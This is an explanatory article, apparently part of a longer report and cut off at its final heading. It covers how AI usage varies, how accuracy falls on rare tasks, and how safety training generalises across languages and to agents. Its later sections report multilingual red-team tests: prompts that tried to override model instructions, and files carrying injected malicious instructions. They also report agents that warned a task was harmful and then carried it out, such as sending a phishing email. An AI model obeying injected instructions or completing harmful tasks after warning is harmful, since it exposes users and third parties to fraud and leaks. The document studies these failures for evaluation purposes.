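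Even these clusters left out 5–9% of each country's conversations. Some may be unusual requests, and others may be too vague to classify. Someone would have to read them to find out, which is possible with donated conversations but not with Clio's output.

### Hours, seasons and experience

Earlier editions of Anthropic's Economic Index each covered seven days. The June 2026 edition samples conversations continuously and shows how much the mix of uses changes within a week. In chat and Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m.

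Some changes are seasonal. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test set that matched the May average would give tax questions an eighth of the weight they had that day, when mistakes might be especially harmful. Because the deadline comes every year, a developer with a full year of logs could plan for it.

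Differences between new and experienced users are harder to interpret. In the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier used Claude more for work, by 7 percentage points. Their requests were also slightly more varied, with the top ten tasks making up 20.7% of their use, compared with 22.2% for newer users. Experienced users more often wanted help with AI research and manuscript revision, while newer users more often wanted haikus, sports scores and party food ideas.

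Experienced users' conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 points with controls for model, country and type of use. So the same task can have different error rates for different people. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, or people with poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the comparison.

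Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed their habits very little. Most of the change in the overall mix of uses came from new users with different habits. The number of different purposes and subjects each person brought to Copilot even fell, by roughly 10–30% over their time in the study. Total use can therefore become more varied even as each person's use narrows.

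### Countries and languages

Daepp and Slaughter compared Bing Copilot use in 227 countries between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country, each with at least five conversations, for a total of 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations. Schooling was the leading use in about two-thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per person), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69).

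Appel and colleagues found the same pattern on Claude, where the countries with the lowest incomes had the highest share of coursework. Because the pattern appears in two companies' products, it is less likely to be a quirk of one user base. Both studies suggest that students and technical users may adopt AI first, and casual users later. If so, the mix of uses in poorer countries will shift as more people there adopt AI.

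Language also affects what people ask. In much of Asia and Africa, English's share of Copilot conversations was larger than its share of speakers. Daepp and Slaughter compared each language's use with models' scores in that language on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. Languages in which models averaged below about 65% were rare in the conversations, even when many people speak them. African languages were almost absent, and the five with scores averaged 41.3%.

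This is a correlation from 2024, and models have since improved. But if people avoid languages that a model handles badly, a usage log understates demand for those languages. Making the model more robust could then shift the deployment distribution by attracting requests that are rare in the old log.

The donated conversations show that the mix of uses can vary within one product. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each of the four countries. Work made up 18.5% in India, compared with 27% in OpenAI's global figures. The participants did paid micro-tasks online and many were students, so office workers would probably show a different mix.

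The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections grew to about a fifth in every country. Among 449 long-term users, it rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months apart. Individual habits changed much more than Hicke and Tomlinson found on Copilot, perhaps because the period was longer and ChatGPT changed a great deal.

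Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 100 of these conversations from each country and found that nearly all of them combined a request with personal disclosure. One Brazilian user pasted a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described preparing for a religious role that a health condition was making hard to fulfil. A fixed set of categories might place this conversation under religion, health or emotional support, but the user needed an answer that dealt with all three.

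These conversations were also less often in the country's main language of use. In India, 88.6% of conversations that asked ChatGPT to perform a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of the expressive ones. The gap mostly reflects differences in topic, and the language detector makes mistakes on Hindi and Urdu written in Latin script. Even so, an English-only test would cover Indian users' office tasks better than their personal troubles.

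### From chats to long agent sessions

Most of these statistics describe chats, in which a person types a message and reads the reply. But people increasingly use models as *agents* that work through a task in many steps, opening files and running software. According to Anthropic's June 2026 edition, most Claude use was still conversational a year earlier, but sessions increasingly consist of long agent tasks.

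People made similar requests for blog posts and articles across Claude products, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Across all outputs, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

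Prompts have also grown longer. The average prompt on OpenRouter went from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and programming prompts often exceeded 20,000. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to people giving models codebases, documents and transcripts to work on.

Counting user requests misses most of what an agent reads. "Fix the failing test" is an ordinary request, but the agent may then read forty files of private code, an error message from an obscure library and the results of its own earlier edits. Any of these could be out of distribution for the model. The Stanford study excludes agent products, and the February index labels API calls one by one, so neither shows how unusual a whole session was.

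### WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT

Researchers who need real conversations usually use public datasets, each of which comes from an unusual group of people. WildChat's conversations come from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models, through apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in return for permission to publish what they wrote and the replies. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, so conversations they thought worth showing to others may be overrepresented.

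Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat and Bing Copilot conversations from before September 2024. The table shows the share of conversations on several subjects among the least active users of each service, who used it on at most ten days.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

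Overall, WildChat's subjects most resembled those of Copilot's heaviest users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.19 between WildChat's subjects and those of highly active Copilot users, and 0.28 for the least active. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, since it was attached to a search engine and people often used it to look up simple facts. WildChat's later months also contain many prompts built from identical templates, which look more like automated processing than conversation.

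The same caution applies when researchers use WildChat to describe a whole population. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for example, classifies conversations from WildChat's Australian users by whether they are for work and by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how distinctive the public datasets are. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections, hid the assistant's replies and deleted telltale markers such as name placeholders. They then used a simple classifier to identify the source of each conversation from a language model's internal representation of the user's messages. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

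One might expect differences in topic to explain this. At the level of broad categories, the datasets can look similar to each other and to product traffic. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, note that how-to advice makes up about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations and find similar trends in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Suh and Chang therefore selected subsets with the same mix of purposes, topics, follow-up behaviour and lengths. The classifier could still tell the datasets apart nearly as well:

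| Pair (guessing would give 50%) | Original | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

A classifier can exploit differences that don't matter to an assistant, so these figures alone are weak evidence about robustness. In a second experiment that gives stronger evidence, Suh and Chang trained a simulated user on each of the seven datasets and had each one present the same 100 maths problems to the same assistant over several short messages. The assistant solved 9.6% of them with the user trained on WildChat's first release, 24.8% with the one trained on ShareGPT, and 26.8% with the one trained on ShareChat, another collection of shared conversations. The simulation's rules kept success low overall, but the problems were the same, so the gap must come from how the simulated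 users presented them, which a list of task types would not record.

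## How accuracy changes on rare and unfamiliar tasks

The failure-rate formula combines shares from usage records with error rates, which have to come from tests. To learn whether rarity itself causes errors, researchers also need to know how often something like each test item appears in the training data. Companies rarely publish the training data for leading models, so the most direct evidence comes from open models, older models and small models that researchers train themselves.

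### How researchers establish that something is rare

The simplest method is to count how often different concepts or tasks appear in a body of training data and compare the counts with a model's accuracy on each. This can show that accuracy rises with frequency, but not that frequency is the cause, because rare things may also be harder. For example, a snake species that people seldom photograph may also look like several others.

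Search tools can check whether particular phrases appear in training data that are public. Infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues released in 2024, can count how often a string of any length occurs in trillions of tokens of open text. OLMoTrace (2025) builds on it to find passages in the OLMo models' public training data that match parts of a model's response word for word. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, though the model may not have learned the wording from it. A failed search proves much less, because the data may contain the same idea in other words or another language.

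Deleting training data gives stronger evidence. Researchers remove the examples that resemble the test items, train a new model on the rest, and measure how far accuracy falls. If accuracy falls less when the same amount of data is removed at random, the deleted examples must have mattered. The method is limited because a filter that looks for similar images or sentences will miss some of them.

Researchers can also add an invented task to ordinary training data at a rate they choose, or train a small model from scratch, as in the TinyStories experiment. Because they control how often the task appears, they can show that its frequency changes accuracy, at least in models of the size they tested.

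### Ciphers and invented Pig Latin

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a model trained to predict the next word should show traces of that training even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them solvable with a short, fixed procedure.

One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts. In C4, a large public collection of web text, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on message boards use 13 by convention.

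Each model received the shift, a worked example, and 100 sentences to decode. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and under 3% on every other shift. It decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," encoded with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

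This is better evidence than an ordinary count, because a shift of 2 can hardly be more difficult than a shift of 3. The counts are still only a proxy for how often each shift appears in GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from C4.

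Pig Latin gave a similar result. It moves the first consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". The team invented a version called Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" instead. GPT-4 encoded 39% of sentences correctly in Pig Latin and 13% in Boar Etruscan. Real versions of Pig Latin also differ in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. The team found 68 mentions of the most common version in the Pile, another public text collection, and 8 of the rarest. GPT-4 was less accurate on the rarer versions, with accuracy falling from 42% on the most common to 23% on the rarest.

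GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely string of words. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely ones. This may be because a model that is unsure what the letters spell tends to produce a sentence that people might plausibly write. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it was right 21% of the time for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

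A request can look completely familiar and still have an unlikely answer. Screening requests for unusual wording would miss these cases because only the answer is unusual.

### Counting concepts in images

Image models provide a second early body of evidence, and their training data are often public. Much of the work is on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can sort images into categories without being trained on that specific task. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification, a name that suggests the categories are new to the model.

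In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appeared in five training datasets of captioned images. They searched the captions for each concept's name, used a separate model to tag the images, and counted a training example only if both the caption and the image matched. Checking both was necessary because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and its caption had no listed concept in common.

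They then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. On average, performance rose in a straight line with the *logarithm* of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

Each equal gain in accuracy requires ten times as many examples. In a hypothetical case where 100 images of a concept gave 40% accuracy and 1,000 gave 50%, it would take 10,000 to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Collecting data from another part of the web would not help much, because concepts that were rare in one dataset were usually rare in the others.

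Models might also do badly on rare concepts because the training data contain fewer images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, researchers deleted the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million and trained a new model. Accuracy fell substantially, but the model still did worse on rarer concepts. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

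The team then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Some of that gap may come from species that are hard to tell apart. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as these models improved.

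The straight line describes averages over groups of concepts with similar frequencies. It reveals little about any single concept, so a developer could not use it to predict accuracy on wormsnakes, for example.

### Why CLIP copes with unfamiliar images

CLIP provides some of the best evidence that broad training helps. Earlier classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs lost much of their accuracy on sketches, paintings and unusual viewpoints, while CLIP lost far less. But CLIP differed from those classifiers in several ways, including its dataset size, use of captions and training objective.

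Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes of robustness independently in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They found that the diversity of the training images was the main cause, while captions and dataset size contributed little on their own.

Diverse training data might help by teaching a model features that work on new kinds of image, or simply by including sketches and paintings similar to the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed images from CLIP's training data until its closest matches to the test images were no closer than ImageNet's. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches cannot fully explain CLIP's performance.

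Their second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed entire visual styles from the training data. One training set contained only natural photographs, and CLIP models trained on it did much worse on drawings, paintings and other renditions. The team concluded that training examples in the same style as the test images explained a significant part of CLIP's apparent robustness.

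The two results are compatible. A model trained on many sketches can recognise a sketch unlike any of them more easily than a model trained on none. Broad training seems to have helped CLIP mostly by including styles that would otherwise have been out of distribution, though it also seems to have helped somewhat with images that were still unusual.

### What later language models changed

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first *reasoning models*. Through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for good results, it learned to write out a long series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their earlier tests on a preview version of o1.

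Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared with o1. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, which people rarely do, with 99.9%. Scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so two of the tasks were also tested in harder versions. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better with a cipher shift of 13 than with 12, except when the answers were highly probable sentences.

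The probability of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Reasoning made o1 nearly as accurate at decoding the rarer cipher and forming the rarer acronyms as it was on the more common versions, but it wrote far more tokens for the rarer ones.

Rare words can still cause errors in recent models. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models recognise grammatical sentences when the sentences contain common, rare or very rare words. When six models answered yes-or-no questions about one kind of passive sentence, their average accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with very rare ones. In a test of seven models that did not use yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8% on the same sentences but rose slightly on one construction with "there". The effect of rare words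 therefore varied by construction and was not simply a general loss of grammatical ability.

Larger models have an advantage on rare tasks that does not depend on writing out steps. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain this with a simplified model that has room for only $N$ features, or patterns in the data. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and its $j$th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$. The usefulness of learning that feature is

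$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

and the best strategy is to keep the $N$ features with the highest values. Suppose one task makes up 96% of the data and another 4%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have values of 0.96, 0.24, 0.107 and 0.06. The first feature of the rare task has a value of only 0.04, so a model with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task. A model with room for five learns something, because the common task's fifth feature is worth slightly less than 0.04.

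Training also happens in small batches, and a small model may forget a rare task between the batches that include it. Each update for the common tasks overwrites some of what the model learned about the rare one. A larger model has already learned the common tasks well, so those updates are smaller and overwrite less of what it learned about the rare task.

To test how models learn rare tasks, Huang and colleagues added two invented tasks to the training data of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The most common version of a task appeared about 1,000 times in every batch, and the rarest appeared once every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer versions, and they also solved examples that were kept out of training. Models learned less from 100 examples together every 100 batches than from one example in every batch, although the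 total was the same.

This is good evidence that frequency causes the difference, because only the task's frequency changed. However, even the largest of these models is small by commercial standards, and the tasks used arbitrary tokens. Huang and colleagues point out that adding more examples of an important task may be cheaper than training a larger model.

### Accuracy by language

Many people's requests are unusual because of the language they are written in. MMLU-ProX tests models on the same questions in each of its languages, so harder subject matter can't explain the low scores in African languages that Daepp and Slaughter reported. A model may misread the question, or it may have learned the relevant fact in English and fail to use it in Zulu. The test's translation may also contain mistakes.

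These causes call for different remedies. Training on more text in a language should reduce misreading. If the model has learned the fact but fails to recall it, training on questions and answers in several languages might help more. Asking the same question in English would help tell these causes apart, because a model that fails in both languages may not know the answer.

The extra errors are also concentrated among certain users. Someone who writes only in Wolof faces the higher error rate with every request, and the model's safe behaviour may be less reliable for them too.

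### The dispute over reasoning models

The success of o1 and its successors raised the question of whether a chain of thought lets a model solve problems unlike those in its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a chain of thought mostly reproduces patterns from training. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters so that they could control what the models had seen. The problems used two operations. One moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moved every letter in the string one position to the left. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate string.

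The models wrote the whole solution correctly every time on combinations of operations they had seen in training. Models trained on three of the four possible combinations had an accuracy of 0.01% on the fourth, which applied the position shift twice. Accuracy was zero when the test included an operation that was absent from training.

The written steps and the answers often disagreed. In the test with two position shifts, the intermediate step was always right and the final answer almost always wrong. In another test, models learned the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. The steps were all wrong because the models used the order from training, but the final answers were all correct because the order doesn't affect the result. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly said that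 reasoning improves results, but that the text a model writes isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside it.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. But they learned an unseen combination in further training when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data.

Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. If $B$ is the largest possible loss on any problem, $\Delta$ is the distance between the training and test distributions (from 0 to 1), and $n$ is the number of training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

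$$R_{\text{test}} \leq \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test distribution and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss in training. This is only an upper limit. When the two distributions don't overlap at all, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the worst loss that is possible. The theorem therefore allows a model to fail on unfamiliar problems, but it gives no reason to expect failure.

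The experiments are more persuasive, though they cover a narrow case. Goedecke, a blogger who said the study was not "a very good paper", described a model with about 600,000 parameters. In the current version of the study, the same pattern appears in models with up to 3 billion parameters. It also appears in two ordinary language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on the letter problems, so size alone does not seem to explain the failures.

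A lack of variety in the training tasks may explain more of these failures. Two operations allow only four combinations, so learning each operation separately had little benefit. The transformer that Abedsoltan and colleagues trained on 122 tasks did learn to recombine familiar parts.

The training method also affects accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of steps. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes models trained only on three-step problems. Those that only imitated worked solutions became less accurate on unseen combinations as the number of steps grew. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unseen combinations of two to eight steps by 40.3% on average, but helped much less on combinations the models had already seen. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also reports better results on new combinations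 from rewarding models for correct final outputs. Today's reasoning models have had this kind of training.

Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence against reading the "mirage" result as general. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve the logic problem 3-SAT, and supplied a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the solutions could not have been in the training data.

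These proofs may still consist largely of familiar techniques in new combinations. If so, they would fit the idea that models depend on what they learned in training, but not the claim that models can't go beyond it. Zhao and colleagues' models failed on a new combination of two operations they had been trained on, whereas the models behind these proofs must have combined far more.

The proofs are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a developer can run a model many times on an open problem and keep only the attempt that passes the proof checker. A person who asks an assistant to read a chart usually gets one answer and has no checker. A model could therefore solve open problems in mathematics and still make frequent mistakes on simple requests.

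### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built their benchmark to measure such mistakes. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, and 58% of them include an image. One question requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

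The team began with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They wrote several variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout, and kept the variants that also caused at least one failure. Four people then answered each original question without a calculator or other tools, and the team dropped any that fewer than three answered correctly. After further checks, 136 groups of four questions remained.

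The team asked 18 models each question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers on a single try. A stricter score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. The group scores 33%, because four of the six answers to the fourth question, picked at random, have a one-in-three chance of all being correct.

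| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% on the stricter score. Some drop is inevitable because the stricter score requires 16 correct answers. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the stricter score would be 61%. The best models scored higher because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

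GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of a model that almost always failed on the same questions. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% when allowed four, so asking again would rarely have helped. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied between tries.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. They base this on the models' scores of 99% to 100% for getting at least one answer right in each group of 16 tries. This is a generous standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% even though it seems to have been unable to answer about 2% of the individual questions.

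Small changes to a question affected whether models answered it correctly, though the variants were about as difficult as the originals on average. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question groups with any error had errors on just one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models answered that variant incorrectly in 78 of 108 attempts, and gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. A correct answer to one question is therefore only weak evidence that a model will answer a close variant correctly.

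Nobody counted how often similar questions appear in the models' training data, so these questions may not be out of distribution. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. This resembles GPT-4's tendency to output likely sentences when it decoded ciphers. A new question can be especially misleading when it looks almost the same as a common one.

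Visual perception was a much larger problem, accounting for 73% of wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had already listed counting objects in images and reasoning about physical space among the weaknesses of leading systems. Question types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People often made mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but counted objects easily. A developer who tests only what people find difficult would miss many of the models' failures.

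More reasoning helped with text and symbols but did little for vision. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, while its strict score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A company that reduces reasoning to save money could therefore lose much of the reliability its model showed in tests.

The exam doesn't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because the team selected questions that had made models fail. All the models in the table except Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came out after the team had finished collecting questions, which makes the selection less unfair to them. The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because the people who took it answered only the original questions, and only once. They got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' score on one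 try.

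## Why safety training may not reach every kind of request

A model may mishandle an unfamiliar request because it can't do the task, or it may understand the request and still respond in a way its developer trained it to avoid. This second failure can happen because a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining but learns safe behaviour mainly in post-training, from far fewer and less varied examples.

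### Many abilities, few examples

A model may be able to read Kiswahili and follow a story over hundreds of pages even if most of its safety training examples were short English chats. A request can then be within the model's abilities but outside the situations in which the model learned to behave safely. By Wang and colleagues' definition, that request is in distribution for pretraining but OOD for post-training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this problem "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken*.

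Training examples alone may not determine which rule a model learns. Suppose every example of refusing to help with fraud is a short English conversation in which the user asks a question. The rule "don't help with fraud" fits all of them, but so does "don't answer questions about fraud in short English conversations". The two rules give different results only outside such conversations, such as when the request is in Kiswahili, comes ninety messages into a conversation, or tells an agent to commit the fraud itself.

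Broad pretraining creates this gap but also helps close it. A model that has learned that an English sentence and its Kiswahili translation mean the same thing may treat them alike, even if all its safety examples were in English. Testing is needed to find out how much safe behaviour carries over.

### Tests in ten languages

An international network of AI safety institutes and other government bodies has run joint tests of this kind. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one from early 2025 on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full test had 699 prompts, of which 251 were attempts to make the model disregard its instructions, for example by revealing a password. The rest covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Native speakers checked the translations, and human reviewers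 judged whether the answers were acceptable.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language was within about 10–15% of English, so most safe behaviour did carry over. The gaps varied a good deal by language and type of request:

| Language | Result compared with English |
|---|---|
| French | About 1 point apart overall, but 8–10 points worse on attempts to override instructions |
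| Japanese | Such attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time on one model (26.3% in English) and 33% on the other (23%) |
| Korean | 98 attempts succeeded only in Korean, and 29 only in English |
| Farsi | 21 cases in which only the English answer was acceptable |
| Cantonese | No significant difference in how often answers were unacceptable |

The Farsi and Cantonese teams did not test attempts to override instructions, which may be why the gaps they found look small. On those attempts, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese is a common language, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both models also did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages, one by about 8 points and the other by about 14.

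Some failures involved no trickery. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised avoiding direct contact and reporting it to the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar in many ways but recommended talking to the neighbour.

The models often replied in a different language from the prompt, which complicates the comparison. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin. Most results also come from a single run with few reviewers. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, but people may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

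The exercise mainly aimed to develop a shared way of testing, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Both models are now old, but the problem persists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites emerging evidence that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with less training data and in prompts that mix languages.

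### Tests of agents

The network's next exercise tested agents, which can do harm directly instead of only describing how. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open one, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not send real emails or move real money.

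In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In 38, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction that the agent was supposed to ignore. In the other 25, the request was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. For instance, an agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

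The table shows pass rates in seven of the languages. Some figures are weighted averages of results for smaller groups of tasks.

| Language | Larger model, all tasks | Smaller model, all tasks | Larger model, harmful requests | Smaller model, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% | 49% | 33% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% | 44% | 27% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 43% | – |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 33% | 13% |
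| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 41% | 31% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | – | – |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | – | – |

Differences of a few points mean little here, because two points is only about three tasks. The French and Korean teams also put the larger model's English score at about 60%, not 57%. But some gaps are large. In Kiswahili, the smaller model refused 13% of harmful requests, compared with 33% in English, and it refused none of the 29 that involved leaking sensitive information.

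When the Korean team compared results on the same tasks in both languages, fifty tasks passed only in English and nine only in Korean, which is strong evidence of a real difference. The agents asked for clarification or confirmation more often in English, while in Korean they tended to start work straight away. The smaller model, however, scored 11 points higher in French than in English.

Even in English, the larger model refused only about half of the harmful requests. This suggests that the move from chat to agent work may matter more than the change of language. Seah and colleagues adapted some tasks from chat tests by turning questions like "how can I do this" into "do this for me". But the two exercises used different models, tasks and scoring, so we can't tell how much of the drop from the chat results came from the format.

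Some agents warned that a task was harmful and then did it anyway. This may be because their safety training came mostly from chats, where a warning is often an adequate response. A warning doesn't prevent harm if the agent then carries out the task, for example by sending a phishing email.

### When weak ability looks like safety

Both models were less safe in Farsi than in English overall, but they were safer in Farsi when the user was harmless and a file contained a malicious instruction. The Farsi team suspected that the models were worse at following the malicious instruction in Farsi. They found that an agent that began a harmful task often finished it in English but only got partway in Farsi. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their ability improves.

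A simple formula shows why. Let $r$ be the probability that an agent refuses a harmful task and $a$ the probability that it succeeds if it tries. The probability of harm is then

$$P(\text{harm}) = (1 - r)\,a$$

Suppose an agent refuses 50% of harmful tasks in English and succeeds at 80% of those it attempts, so it does harm in 40% of cases. In Farsi it refuses only 40% but succeeds at just 50% of those it attempts, so it does harm in 30% of cases and looks safer. If its ability in Farsi rises to the English level while its refusal rate stays the same, it does harm in 48% of cases.

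Better general training can make a model both more accurate and more dangerous on unfamiliar requests. Refusal rates are a better guide to safety training than the amount of harm done, because the amount of harm done leaves out an agent's failed attempts to do harm.

### Long conversations

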